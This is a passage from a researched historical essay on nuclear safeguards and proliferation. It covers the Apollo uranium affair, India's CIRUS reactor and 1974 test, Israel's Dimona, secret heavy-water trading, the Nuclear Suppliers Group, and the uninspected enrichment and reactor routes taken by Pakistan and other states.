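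Suspicion fell on Israel. The company's president, Zalman Shapiro, had close business ties there, and Israelis who visited the plant in 1968 included Rafi Eitan, a senior intelligence officer. In 1976 a senior CIA official told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulation of such plants, that the CIA believed the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons program. This belief was reportedly based partly on environmental samples from Israel that contained unusually highly enriched uranium, like the uranium the U.S. government had supplied to Apollo. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the commission, and Roger Mattson, who had led one of its inquiries into the affair, argued in a 2010 article that diversion was the more likely explanation.

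But Apollo was a messy plant by modern standards, and it handled HEU in the forms that are hardest to measure. Uranium went into ducts, floors, filters and buried waste. Other American plants of the time also had large unexplained losses, and no foreign government was suspected in those cases. The Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI investigated for years without establishing that a theft took place. In a 1978 report that the government kept secret for decades, the GAO criticized the agencies for not sharing information with one another and could not say whether a diversion had occurred. Shapiro denied the allegation until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged him.

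If the uranium did go to Israel, it was stolen from a domestic plant with the help of insiders, so the case is not evidence about whether states abide by safeguards on imports. The dispute is relevant because it began with a gap between the plant's records and its measured inventory. Investigators had access to the plant, its staff and its records, and had the full powers of the US government behind them, but they could not establish whether 90 kg of HEU had been stolen or lost as waste.

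## Reactors and heavy water supplied on a promise

In the 1950s and 1960s, several suppliers exported reactors and heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, with little or no inspection to check it. These exports are the natural comparison for inspected supplies, where the known plutonium experiments involved a few grams in total. India and Israel were the most important recipients. India exploded a nuclear device made with these exports, and Israel almost certainly used them to build its arsenal.

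### India's reactor and the 1974 test

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor modeled on its own NRX reactor. The reactor was aid under the Colombo Plan, through which richer Commonwealth countries helped Asian ones. India provided the site, labor and local materials, and Canada paid for design, manufacturing and supervision, according to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), a campaign group, puts Canada's share at $9.5 million of about $17 million. The United States also agreed in 1956 to supply heavy water, and it shipped about 19 tonnes in 1960. The reactor started up that July. It was named CIRUS, and the last two letters stand for the United States.

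India made a separate promise to each supplier, and neither promise mentioned explosives. It told Canada that it would use "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" only for peaceful purposes, according to Abraham and Ramana, who have written histories of the Indian program. It told the United States that it would use the heavy water in connection with research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

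Canada and India agreed on how to check India's promise to Canada in a confidential letter of February 1960. Two months later a Canadian diplomat showed the letter to an American official but would not let him keep a copy, so its terms are known from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel. According to the letter itself, this was impossible, because Indian elements would be in the same core and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which.

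The American told the Canadian he thought this left Canada with no safeguards. The Canadian agreed, off the record, that the terms were bad. The head of Canada's nuclear company had negotiated the original deal with Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear program, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew about it. By the time safeguards came up, Canada was too deeply involved to walk away. Canadian officials also feared that India would finish the reactor alone and load it entirely with Indian fuel, and that it would then fail and embarrass Canada. Meanwhile, Canadian diplomats were arguing at the IAEA for strong inspections, and both governments wanted to keep the letter quiet.

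To extract the plutonium, India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, on the same site as CIRUS, and opened it in the mid-1960s. The extent of foreign help is disputed. Historians of the program report that an American firm, Vitro International, worked on the design. Lawrence Scheinman, an American scholar of the IAEA, wrote in a 1987 book, excerpted in Gruber's *Reading Material On Nonproliferation*, that the United States published technical information on reprocessing after France did so in 1955, but shared no hardware or industrial know-how. Either way, the plant was Indian, and no supplier had the right to inspect it.

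India's policy changed after it made the promises. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, who had opposed nuclear weapons, died in May 1964. That October, Bhabha said India could make a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. In November the new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, effectively approved work on a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which he said could dig tunnels and clear mountains.

The suppliers saw the risk and warned India. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that Canadian inspectors who visited Trombay in June 1968 saw data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device. In November 1970 American diplomats told India in writing that the United States would not consider any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium a peaceful use. Around the same time, India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. In October 1971 the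 Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that an explosive made with plutonium from Canadian-supplied reactors would force Canada to reassess its cooperation. She dismissed this as "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *India, Pakistan and the Middle East*.

The suppliers could not tell from any of this whether India had decided to test. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator judged that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain the loss as scrap or processing losses. That August, American analysts put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and Gandhi apparently approved the final preparations the following month. The documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that Washington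 then gave the issue less attention. Intelligence reporting on it declined over the 20 months before the test, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did not act on a paper proposing ways to discourage India.

India exploded a nuclear device on the morning of 18 May 1974, and its foreign secretary telephoned the American embassy to say that the explosion was peaceful. David Schneider, who was running the embassy that day, wrote in a cable on the legal position, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), that the United States had a problem with India if the plutonium came from CIRUS, but that the Indians did not accept the American reading of the agreement.

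India's argument had some basis in the text. The two sides had not defined "peaceful" in 1956, and the United States and the Soviet Union both later ran programs to develop nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the benefits of such explosions. India also argued that a supplier could not change the meaning of a promise by sending a letter 14 years later. The suppliers replied that nobody can build a peaceful nuclear explosive that isn't also a bomb, which was as true in 1956 as in 1970. The suppliers had the stronger argument. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006) notes that India now admits it tested a weapon design.

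The plutonium's origin in CIRUS is well documented, but the role of the American heavy water took longer to settle. In August 1974 a US official, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), urged the government to clarify whether the American water had been in the reactor when it made the plutonium. He warned that other countries were watching and that ignoring the matter would undermine the 1970 warning. The designers of CIRUS expected it to lose about 0.3% of its heavy water a year. At that rate it would have lost less than one of its 19 tonnes by 1974, so the water was almost certainly still American.

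Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it formally in May 1976. The American response was milder and somewhat evasive. Secretary of State Kissinger told reporters that the material had come from a Canadian reactor without appropriate safeguards, according to NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024). The Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion...'* (1974) records that he privately conceded to the Canadian foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The Soviet Union, which had quietly discouraged a test beforehand, did not criticize India and took over some of Canada's supply.

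In June 1974, Canadian officials guessed that India had 50 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, roughly 6 to 12 significant quantities and far more than one device needed. One of them thought the true figure was near the top of that range or above it. The range was a rough guess at how much India had produced, and India may have separated much less.

According to the State Department cable that gave this estimate (1974), Canadian inspectors privately believed that some of India's weapons-grade stock had come from the Canadian-supplied power reactor in Rajasthan, which was under IAEA safeguards. Their evidence was several fuel bundles that had been removed unusually early, when their plutonium would still have been good for weapons. But operators of a new reactor of this type routinely discharge some fuel early. Rajasthan had also started up only in 1972, the year India shut its reprocessing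 plant for repairs, so if both dates are right, its fuel could hardly have reached the 1974 device. If true, the suspicion would mean a real diversion of inspected material, but nobody has produced evidence that the fuel left the site.

### Israel's reactor at Dimona

France agreed in 1957 to supply Israel's reactor, and both governments kept it secret. *The New Nuclear Nations* (Spector, 1985) describes how Israel admitted that the plant existed only after the United States discovered it, half-built, near Dimona in the Negev desert in 1960. That December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

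Historians, notably Avner Cohen in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), have reconstructed the French side from memoirs, interviews and archives. In 1960 President de Gaulle wanted to pull back from the project, and French diplomats asked Israel to accept international inspection and tried to stop French help with a reprocessing plant. They settled for a public Israeli statement of peaceful intent, and French companies finished the work without inspection. In 1986 Francis Perrin, who had headed the French atomic energy commission, confirmed to a British newspaper that France had supplied a reprocessing plant as well as the reactor.

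In 1959 Norway sold Israel about 20 tonnes of heavy water in exchange for a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect. These terms were much stronger than those Canada accepted from India. But a Norwegian representative looked at the water only once, in 1961, before the reactor was finished, and Norway did not ask again for more than 25 years. In 2005 the BBC reported, based on British archives, that the water was British surplus sold through a Norwegian company, and that British officials had decided not to ask for their own safeguards.

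American officials, who had supplied nothing to Dimona, did more checking than the suppliers. President Kennedy pressed Israel for access, and American scientists visited the site eight times between 1961 and 1969. They came by arrangement, usually for a day, and could not bring their own instruments. They repeatedly reported finding no sign of weapons work, although the 1969 team complained in writing that the restrictions prevented it from ruling such work out. They never saw the underground reprocessing plant. The visits ended after President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met in September 1969 and reached an understanding that neither government has fully disclosed.

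Israel also needed uranium. Declassified American, British and Canadian documents show that Argentina agreed in 1963 to sell it 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore. Canadian intelligence learned of the sale the following year. When American diplomats asked about safeguards, Argentine officials replied that the contract limited the uranium to peaceful use but gave them no right to check. They said they would ask for inspection in future sales. Israel is inferred to have used the uranium at Dimona, because it had no other obvious use for so much.

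In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate. It never arrived. A small West German firm had bought the uranium from a Belgian company, and an Italian company was supposed to process it. Because the whole route ran between members of the European Community, the cargo was under Euratom's control. Euratom worked out within months that the uranium was missing, but it had no police powers, and national investigations produced no result. The governments involved did not tell the public about the loss, which Paul Leventhal, a former US Senate aide, disclosed in 1977.

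According to Spector, American and European officials are convinced that the cargo went to Israel. There is also some direct evidence, because Norwegian police who arrested an Israeli agent in 1973 after a killing in Lillehammer found that paperwork linked him to the ship. But Israel has never acknowledged the operation, and nobody has traced the uranium into a reactor.

The lost cargo is a serious exception to the good record of inspected supplies, and it counts even though the inspectors were European rather than the IAEA's. Roughly 200 tonnes of declared material disappeared from an international inspection system. The accounting worked, since Euratom learned that the uranium had not arrived, but the response failed. The cargo was, however, natural uranium concentrate, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

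Israel has not officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons. In 1985 Spector reported a common estimate of 20 to 25 bombs. A year later Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the London *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the reprocessing plant, and experts who studied them thought Israel might have more than 100. Without inspections, well-informed outsiders had probably underestimated the arsenal by a factor of about four.

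In 1987 Norway asked to use its right to inspect the heavy water, and Israel refused. After long negotiations, Israel agreed in 1990 to sell back about half of it and attributed the rest to ordinary losses. By then the reactor had been running for more than 25 years, and returning the water did not remove the plutonium already made with it.

### Heavy water through brokers

A peaceful-use pledge on heavy water normally extends to the plutonium that a reactor makes with it. By the early 1980s, India wanted to run new reactors free of any such pledge, so it needed heavy water that came without foreign conditions, but its own plants were producing far less than planned.

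In *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986), Gary Milhollin, an American law professor, drew up a material balance for India's heavy water, much as an inspector would, but from newspapers, parliamentary answers and export records. He added up India's domestic production and known imports, then subtracted what each reactor needed to start and what it lost through leaks. He found that in 1985 India was running reactors that needed 157 tonnes more heavy water than it appeared to have. Of the water it did have, 136 tonnes was under safeguards, and India could not legally use it in the new, uninspected reactors. This brought the shortage of unrestricted water to 293 tonnes.

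He then looked for ways to explain the gap. India could have drained about 140 tonnes of unrestricted water from an idle reactor in Rajasthan, but that still left it about 150 tonnes short. By his estimate, errors in his figures for what the reactors needed and lost could account for only about 28 tonnes of this, leaving more than 120 tonnes unexplained. He concluded that India had either diverted safeguarded water or bought some secretly, probably from China, the only producer that could legally have sold it without safeguards. An Indian newspaper had reported that 100 tonnes of pure heavy water arrived from Bombay at one of the new reactors shortly before it started in 1983, and nobody had explained its original source. India and China both denied the trade and gave no figures of their own.

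Some of India's heavy water came through Alfred Hempel, a West German dealer whose companies bought it in one country for a declared customer in another and sent it somewhere else. Norwegian investigators established in the late 1980s that 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, sold to one of his firms in 1983 for supposed use in West Germany, had gone to India through Switzerland. After the fall of Ceaușescu, Romanian officials acknowledged that another 12.5 tonnes, which Norway had sold to Romania in 1986, had also ended up in India. Journalists have reported that Hempel also shipped larger amounts of Chinese and Soviet heavy water to India.

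These cases confirm that a secret trade existed, but they account for little of the gap Milhollin calculated. Only the 15 tonnes had arrived by 1985, so if his arithmetic was right, at least 100 tonnes came from elsewhere. China remains the most likely source, but this is inferred from the heavy-water balance and press reports.

The suppliers reacted late. Norway opened a police investigation in 1988 and almost stopped exporting heavy water. West German authorities had looked into Hempel's firms, but he died in 1989 without a conviction, and West Germany tightened its export laws only after a separate scandal over a chemical weapons plant in Libya. India kept the heavy water. Norway had checked the buyer's stated destination but not whether the goods arrived. Exporters of AI chips have the same weakness when they rely on a customer's end-user statement.

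### Would inspection have changed the outcome?

In these cases, a promise failed when the government that made it wanted a bomb and no inspector could get in the way. Canada and the United States saw India's program coming years ahead, and the United States suspected Israel from 1960. But without inspections they had only suspicions, and they had not agreed beforehand what to do if they were right.

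One objection to this comparison is that India and Israel would have refused inspection, and took uninspected supplies because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb. If so, the comparison shows only that states that want bombs avoid inspectors. Israel fits this explanation quite well. It let the IAEA inspect a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq but fought for years to keep inspectors out of Dimona. Gandhi told Canadian diplomats in April 1968 that she saw no advantage for India in signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968).

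But India did accept inspection when it wanted something enough. In 1963 it turned down a French offer of reactors without safeguards for its Tarapur power station and took American ones with partial safeguards because the United States offered a favorable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. It also accepted inspection of the Canadian power reactors in Rajasthan. In 1976, two years after its nuclear test, it agreed to place 200 tonnes of Soviet heavy water under IAEA safeguards, as a cable in the Ford Library shows.

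Timing also weakens the objection. Canada negotiated the CIRUS deal in 1956, under Nehru, eight years before an Indian prime minister approved work on an explosive. Bhabha was probably already thinking about a bomb, and he resisted controls. But an inspection clause signed then would have bound Nehru's successors, who would have had to break it openly or start again with another reactor. India's own reactor of the same kind, Dhruva, did not start until 1985, though India could surely have built it sooner if it had been unable to use CIRUS for a bomb. A delay of a few years seems likely, with the eleven years between the 1974 test and Dhruva's start-up as a rough upper limit.

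Inspections would probably have kept CIRUS out of India's bomb program and delayed its test, but would not have kept India from a bomb. The effect on Israel is harder to guess, because Dimona depended on France and the French government had its own reasons to help. Israel relied on foreign suppliers for the reactor, the heavy water and the uranium, so a refusal at any stage would have delayed it. One strict supplier would not have been enough to stop the project, though. If Norway had insisted on regular inspection visits, Israel could have looked for heavy water elsewhere.

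Two countries are a small sample, and people remember them because they built bombs. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of the reactors, uranium and heavy water exported on a bare promise, including those that went to states with no interest in weapons. Without one, it's impossible to say how often the promises failed. The two cases do show how serious a single failure can be. CIRUS alone may have made enough plutonium for up to a dozen bombs by 1974.

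### The suppliers tighten their terms

Suppliers had begun to coordinate before India's test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to require IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material and specialized equipment they export to states without nuclear weapons. In 1971 a group of exporters, later called the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, started working out which goods this covered. It published its "trigger list" in September 1974, four months after the test. Members require safeguards when they sell any item on the list, such as a reactor, heavy water or a reprocessing plant. The list closed the gap that had let India acquire CIRUS without safeguards, but the safeguards were still item-specific.

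France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed out of the Zangger Committee, was then negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany was selling both enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil. These buyers would have accepted inspection, but the worry was that a government with a store of separated plutonium could break its agreement and have a bomb before anyone reacted. In 1975 the United States brought France, West Germany, the Soviet Union and others together in London, and this group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

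The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which its members sent to the IAEA in January 1978, required buyers to promise explicitly not to use supplied items in any nuclear explosive. A buyer could therefore no longer argue, as India had, that a promise of peaceful use allowed a "peaceful" explosion. The guidelines also required safeguards on listed items and on certain plants that the buyer later built with the same technology, and the buyer needed the supplier's consent before passing on sensitive goods. The members agreed to "exercise restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing plants. South Korea had already dropped its French plant under American pressure, and France abandoned Pakistan's in 1978. Spector, writing in 1985, knew of no completed sale of such a plant since 1976, though West Germany went ahead with parts of its deal with Brazil.

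Some suppliers wanted stricter terms. In October 1974 the US Congress gave itself 60 days to block any cooperation agreement involving a reactor above five megawatts. Canada decided in 1976 to sell only to states that had joined the treaty or accepted safeguards on everything they had. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made the same demand, known as full-scope safeguards. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, attributes this law to the discovery in 1976 of a "secret" American role in supplying CIRUS's heavy water. But the Atomic Energy Commission's paper described the American supply as widely known in August 1974, because Canadian officials kept mentioning it, though Congress may well have heard about it late.

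Threats to cut off nuclear supplies seem to have led some governments to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy, Japan and South Korea had been slow to join, but all three ratified the treaty within about two years of India's test. O'Mahoney (2020) argues that the test strengthened the treaty's supporters in Washington and Ottawa, who then threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified it. All three governments were American allies with growing nuclear power programs, which made them unusually easy to persuade.

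Cutting off a buyer could also weaken safeguards. Canada ended its cooperation with Pakistan in 1976 and gave up its leverage, and Pakistan learned to make its own fuel for the Canadian-supplied power reactor at Karachi. The IAEA had counted every Canadian fuel bundle on arrival, but it could not do that with the Pakistani ones. From late 1981 until the agency tightened its monitoring in early 1983, American officials feared that Pakistan might be secretly removing spent fuel. No one has shown that it did.

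The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a whole did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply until 1992, 18 years after India's test and a year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret program. Several members had resisted, partly because they wanted the business. In 2008, the United States urged the group to exempt India from the rule, and it did. India agreed to place its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its military ones closed to inspectors. It shut CIRUS down in 2010, after 50 years of operation, without ever putting it under IAEA inspection.

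## The other routes to a bomb: uninspected and home-built plants

CIRUS and Dimona could make bomb material because nobody had, or used, the right to inspect them properly. Once suppliers insisted on inspection, a government that wanted a bomb had to either cheat at its inspected reactors or get its material elsewhere. The table covers nine states that built a bomb, or developed a possible route to one, after about 1970. All nine had at least one foreign-supplied reactor under IAEA inspection.

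| State | Inspected supplies | Route it took instead | Foreign help | How outsiders found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | American research reactor, Canadian power reactor | Uranium enrichment at Kahuta | Stolen Dutch designs, equipment from Western firms, China | British and American officials noticed purchases, 1978–79 | Able to build a bomb by the late 1980s, tests in 1998 |
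| India after 1974 | American and Canadian power reactors | Plutonium from its Dhruva reactor | Little for the reactor itself | India announced the reactor | Tests in 1998 |
| South Africa | American research reactor, French power reactors | Its own enrichment plant at Valindaba | Western equipment, suspected West German help | A Soviet satellite spotted a test site, 1977 | Six bombs, dismantled around 1990 |
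| Argentina | West German and Canadian power reactors | Enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu | Equipment from Swiss and other firms | Argentina announced it, 1983 | No bomb |
| Brazil | American power reactor, West German enrichment technology | The navy's own enrichment program | Unclear | Brazil announced it, 1987 | No bomb |
| Iraq | Soviet and French research reactors | Secret enrichment by several methods | German engineers, European firms | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | No bomb |
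| Libya | Soviet research reactor | Imported enrichment equipment | A. Q. Khan's network | Western intelligence and a seized cargo, 2003 | Gave up the program |
| Iran | American research reactor | Enrichment at Natanz | A. Q. Khan's network | An exile group, 2002 | No known bomb, plants attacked in 2025 and 2026 |
| Syria | Small Chinese research reactor | Reactor at Dair Alzour | North Korea | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

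Nobody has shown that any of the nine states took bomb material from the inspected supplies in the second column, though Iraq planned to in 1990. So the claim that states used other routes holds up well, but "home-built" is a less accurate description of those routes. India and Brazil relied mainly on their own engineers, as did South Africa and Argentina, which used rather more foreign equipment. The other five relied heavily on foreign designs or hardware, which differed from safeguarded supplies mainly in being uninspected.

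### Pakistan's inspected reactor

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto became Pakistan's leader in December 1971, just after India defeated Pakistan in a war. Within two months he gathered the country's top scientists in Multan and told them that Pakistan would build nuclear weapons, according to Spector's *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (1984).

Pakistan had two supplied reactors, both under IAEA inspection. The American one was a small research reactor that started in 1965 and probably helped the weapons program only by training people. The other was KANUPP, a 137-megawatt power reactor near Karachi that Canada completed in the early 1970s, with American heavy water and Canadian fuel. In normal operation it made about 24 kg of plutonium a year, or three significant quantities.

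To use that plutonium, Pakistan needed a reprocessing plant. In 1974 it ordered one from a French firm, for a site at Chashma, that could have handled more than five times the spent fuel KANUPP produced. France insisted on IAEA safeguards at the plant and later abandoned the sale. Meanwhile, Pakistan was building a smaller plant near Rawalpindi, called New Labs, with help from the same French firm and a Belgian one. New Labs could separate an estimated 10 to 20 kg of plutonium a year, and Pakistan refused to let inspectors in.

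Pakistan owned New Labs outright and no inspector could enter it, but inspection of a single supplied reactor had left the plant without fuel it could lawfully process. All of Pakistan's spent fuel came from inspected reactors, and moving it to an uninspected plant would have broken the safeguards agreements. If Pakistan had started the plant, other governments would have assumed that the fuel came from KANUPP. Spector knew of no reprocessing at New Labs by 1984.

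The IAEA then lost track of KANUPP's fuel, because Pakistan began replacing the Canadian bundles, which inspectors had counted, with bundles it made itself. Pakistan announced in September 1980 that it could make them, but it had already loaded the first one that July, according to Salim, Ahmed and Butt in *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*. Pakistan would not let inspectors monitor its new fuel plant, so they no longer knew how much fuel KANUPP should have.

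On 17 September 1981 the IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, privately told the Board of Governors that he could no longer ensure fully reliable inspections in some countries, a warning no Director General had given the Board before. He did not name them, but people in the room told reporters that everyone knew he meant Pakistan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax*. American officials were also telling the press about frequent failures of surveillance equipment at KANUPP and problems accounting for its spent fuel. In August a CIA official had written to his superiors about an IAEA report that Pakistan might have diverted plutonium there, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

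The admission embarrassed Washington, which was about to send Pakistan large amounts of aid. At a Senate hearing that December, Richard Kennedy, the US ambassador to the IAEA, agreed with a study that found the agency's goal for detecting military use "not generally attainable" with current techniques (Ruby, 1981, *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits*). Kennedy said the agency could detect a diversion in Pakistan only with more cameras and more frequent visits.

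The IAEA had asked for both, and for a device to count fuel bundles automatically. Pakistani officials objected that India also made its own fuel and faced no such demands. Pakistan accepted most of the new equipment in November 1982. In March 1983, after about two and a half years in which it could not rule out a diversion, the agency again considered the reactor properly covered.

Spector thought Pakistan could have taken enough plutonium for at most one or two bombs during that time, if it took any. The reactor ran only intermittently until September 1982, the new fuel plant made very little, and inspectors were still visiting. Salim and his colleagues add that the first Pakistani fuel stayed in the core until May 1984, far longer than anyone would leave it to make weapons-grade plutonium. That fits ordinary operation, but it concerns fuel that Pakistan acknowledged, and the suspicion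 was about fuel it may have kept secret. An Indian diplomat claimed to have evidence of short irradiations, which the head of Pakistan's program denied, and the suspicion remains unproved.

Pakistan eventually got weapons plutonium from a heavy-water reactor that it built at Khushab and started in 1998. The IAEA has never inspected it. Pakistan built this reactor rather than use KANUPP, which was several times larger and already running.

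### Kahuta and the stolen designs

Pakistan made its first bombs from uranium that it enriched with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the center richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them in chains called cascades.

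Abdul Qadir Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium for power reactors. The United States had been working with those three governments since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*). In 1975 the Dutch authorities grew suspicious of Khan and barred him from enrichment work. Within months he left for Pakistan and took over its centrifuge program. A Dutch government inquiry found in 1979 that he had given Pakistan "essential gas centrifuge know-how", though nobody could establish exactly what he had passed on.

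Pakistan bought much of the equipment for its plant at Kahuta from firms in Western Europe. A West German company shipped an entire installation for making the uranium gas, in 62 truckloads, without the export license it needed. Many other sales were legal because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list did not name the items. Swiss officials said they had no power to stop exports of unlisted items, and a Dutch manufacturer delivered thousands of steel tubes despite repeated government warnings, as Spector describes.

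Kahuta also needed uninspected uranium. What Pakistan bought directly from Niger fell under an IAEA agreement. But Niger also sold uranium concentrate to Libya, apparently assuming that the IAEA would monitor it because Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Libya hadn't yet concluded its safeguards agreement, and it passed some of the uranium on to Pakistan. Press reports in 1979 put the amount at up to 100 tonnes, or roughly eight significant quantities. Because the uranium wasn't under safeguards, this was not diversion in the narrow sense, but a supplier's uranium very probably ended up in a bomb program.

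Pakistan's purchases exposed the program. In 1978 an official at British Nuclear Fuels noticed that Pakistan had ordered electrical equipment identical to his company's, and a member of parliament raised the matter in the House of Commons. American diplomats had put most of their effort into stopping the French plant at Chashma, which the IAEA would have inspected. When they began that campaign, they apparently knew nothing about Kahuta or New Labs.

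Pakistan continued its weapons program after it was discovered. The United States cut off aid in April 1979. American officials considered a covert operation against Kahuta but rejected it, and they discussed the "brutal" possibility that another country might destroy Pakistan's plants, according to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan’s Lead Role in Pakistani “Shopping Expeditions”* (2021). After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help to get aid to the Afghan resistance. Congress waived its sanctions in 1981 and approved a $3.2 billion aid package. American officials had "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons program by June 1983, according to a memo reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992), but the aid continued until 1990.

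Outsiders misjudged how far the program had got. In late 1981 American and other sources told the Christian Science Monitor that Pakistan needed at least another decade to get its centrifuges running properly. By 1986 US officials believed that it had broken a promise not to enrich uranium above 5%, and most accounts date its ability to assemble a bomb to the second half of the 1980s. Khan and his colleagues had taken somewhat more than ten years to reach that point. Pakistan first tested a bomb in May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests that month.

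China's contribution is harder to establish. Spector reported in 1985 that Pakistan had obtained weapon design information from China, and strong evidence for this came in 2004, when Libya handed over bomb drawings it had received from Khan's network and experts found Chinese text in them. Khan went further in private letters that *The Washington Post* published in 2009, claiming that China had given Pakistan 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, nearly two significant quantities. Both governments rejected the account, and no inspector has been able to check it. If Khan was telling the truth, a nuclear-weapon state gave Pakistan material for a bomb years before Kahuta could have produced it.

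### India, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

None of these four states belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so their uninspected plants broke no safeguards agreement.

Indian engineers designed Dhruva, a 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Trombay, after years of running CIRUS. Dhruva started in 1985, reached full power in 1988, and can make roughly 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium in a good year. India did not need to hide anything, because it used plutonium from these two uninspected research reactors for its 1998 tests and left the fuel of its inspected power reactors alone.

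India used what it had learned from the supplied reactors. After Canada withdrew from the Rajasthan power station, Indian engineers finished the second reactor there themselves, then built two uninspected reactors of the same basic type near Madras. Safeguards on the supplied reactors covered their fuel but not the experience of the people who ran them. So the claim that inspected supplies contributed nothing to weapons programs is too strong, even though the plutonium from those reactors was not diverted.

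South Africa's American research reactor, SAFARI-1, started in 1965 under IAEA safeguards and ran on American HEU. Its fuel loads were too small to supply a bomb program for long. From 1970 South Africa built a pilot enrichment plant at nearby Valindaba, while repeatedly declaring that its aims were peaceful. It bought equipment from the United States and other Western countries and may have had covert West German help. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and American and Soviet pressure stopped the test.

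South Africa continued the program, built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program in 1993. Accounts differ about which plant made the uranium for the bombs. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies* describes a small finishing plant that took its feed from a larger commercial one, whereas Spector and South Africa's own officials attribute the uranium to the pilot plant. After the United States cut off supplies, South Africa also fueled SAFARI-1, an inspected reactor, with uranium from the weapons plant. Safeguards are meant to prevent transfers in the other direction, from inspected facilities to weapons programs.

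Argentina's military government began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia in the late 1970s and kept it secret for five years. Officials revealed it in November 1983, just before an elected president took office, and said it would make only low-enriched fuel. The announcement surprised American officials. Argentina's power reactors ran on natural uranium, and its research reactors needed less than a sixteenth of what the plant could make. A Swiss company supplied generators and a cooling system, and its spokesman said Argentine officials had told the company the plant was for zirconium, a metal used in reactor fuel.

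Brazil offers a rare comparison between an inspected enrichment program using supplied technology and an uninspected, home-built one in the same country. In 1975 West Germany sold Brazil enrichment technology under IAEA safeguards, but the method was unproven and never worked commercially. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges without inspection and had enriched small amounts of uranium by the early 1980s, a success President José Sarney announced in 1987. It remains unclear whether Brazil or its neighbor Argentina ever decided to build a bomb, although Brazil's air force had dug a deep shaft at what looked like a nuclear test site, which a later president publicly closed in 1990. Brazil and Argentina set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material and facilities.

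### Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria

These four had joined the treaty and signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, so they had promised to declare all of their nuclear material.

Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its French-supplied Osirak reactor in June 1981, just before the first fuel went in. IAEA inspectors would have monitored Osirak. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a serious weapons program. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned it soon afterwards as inefficient, and exporters weren't watching for it.

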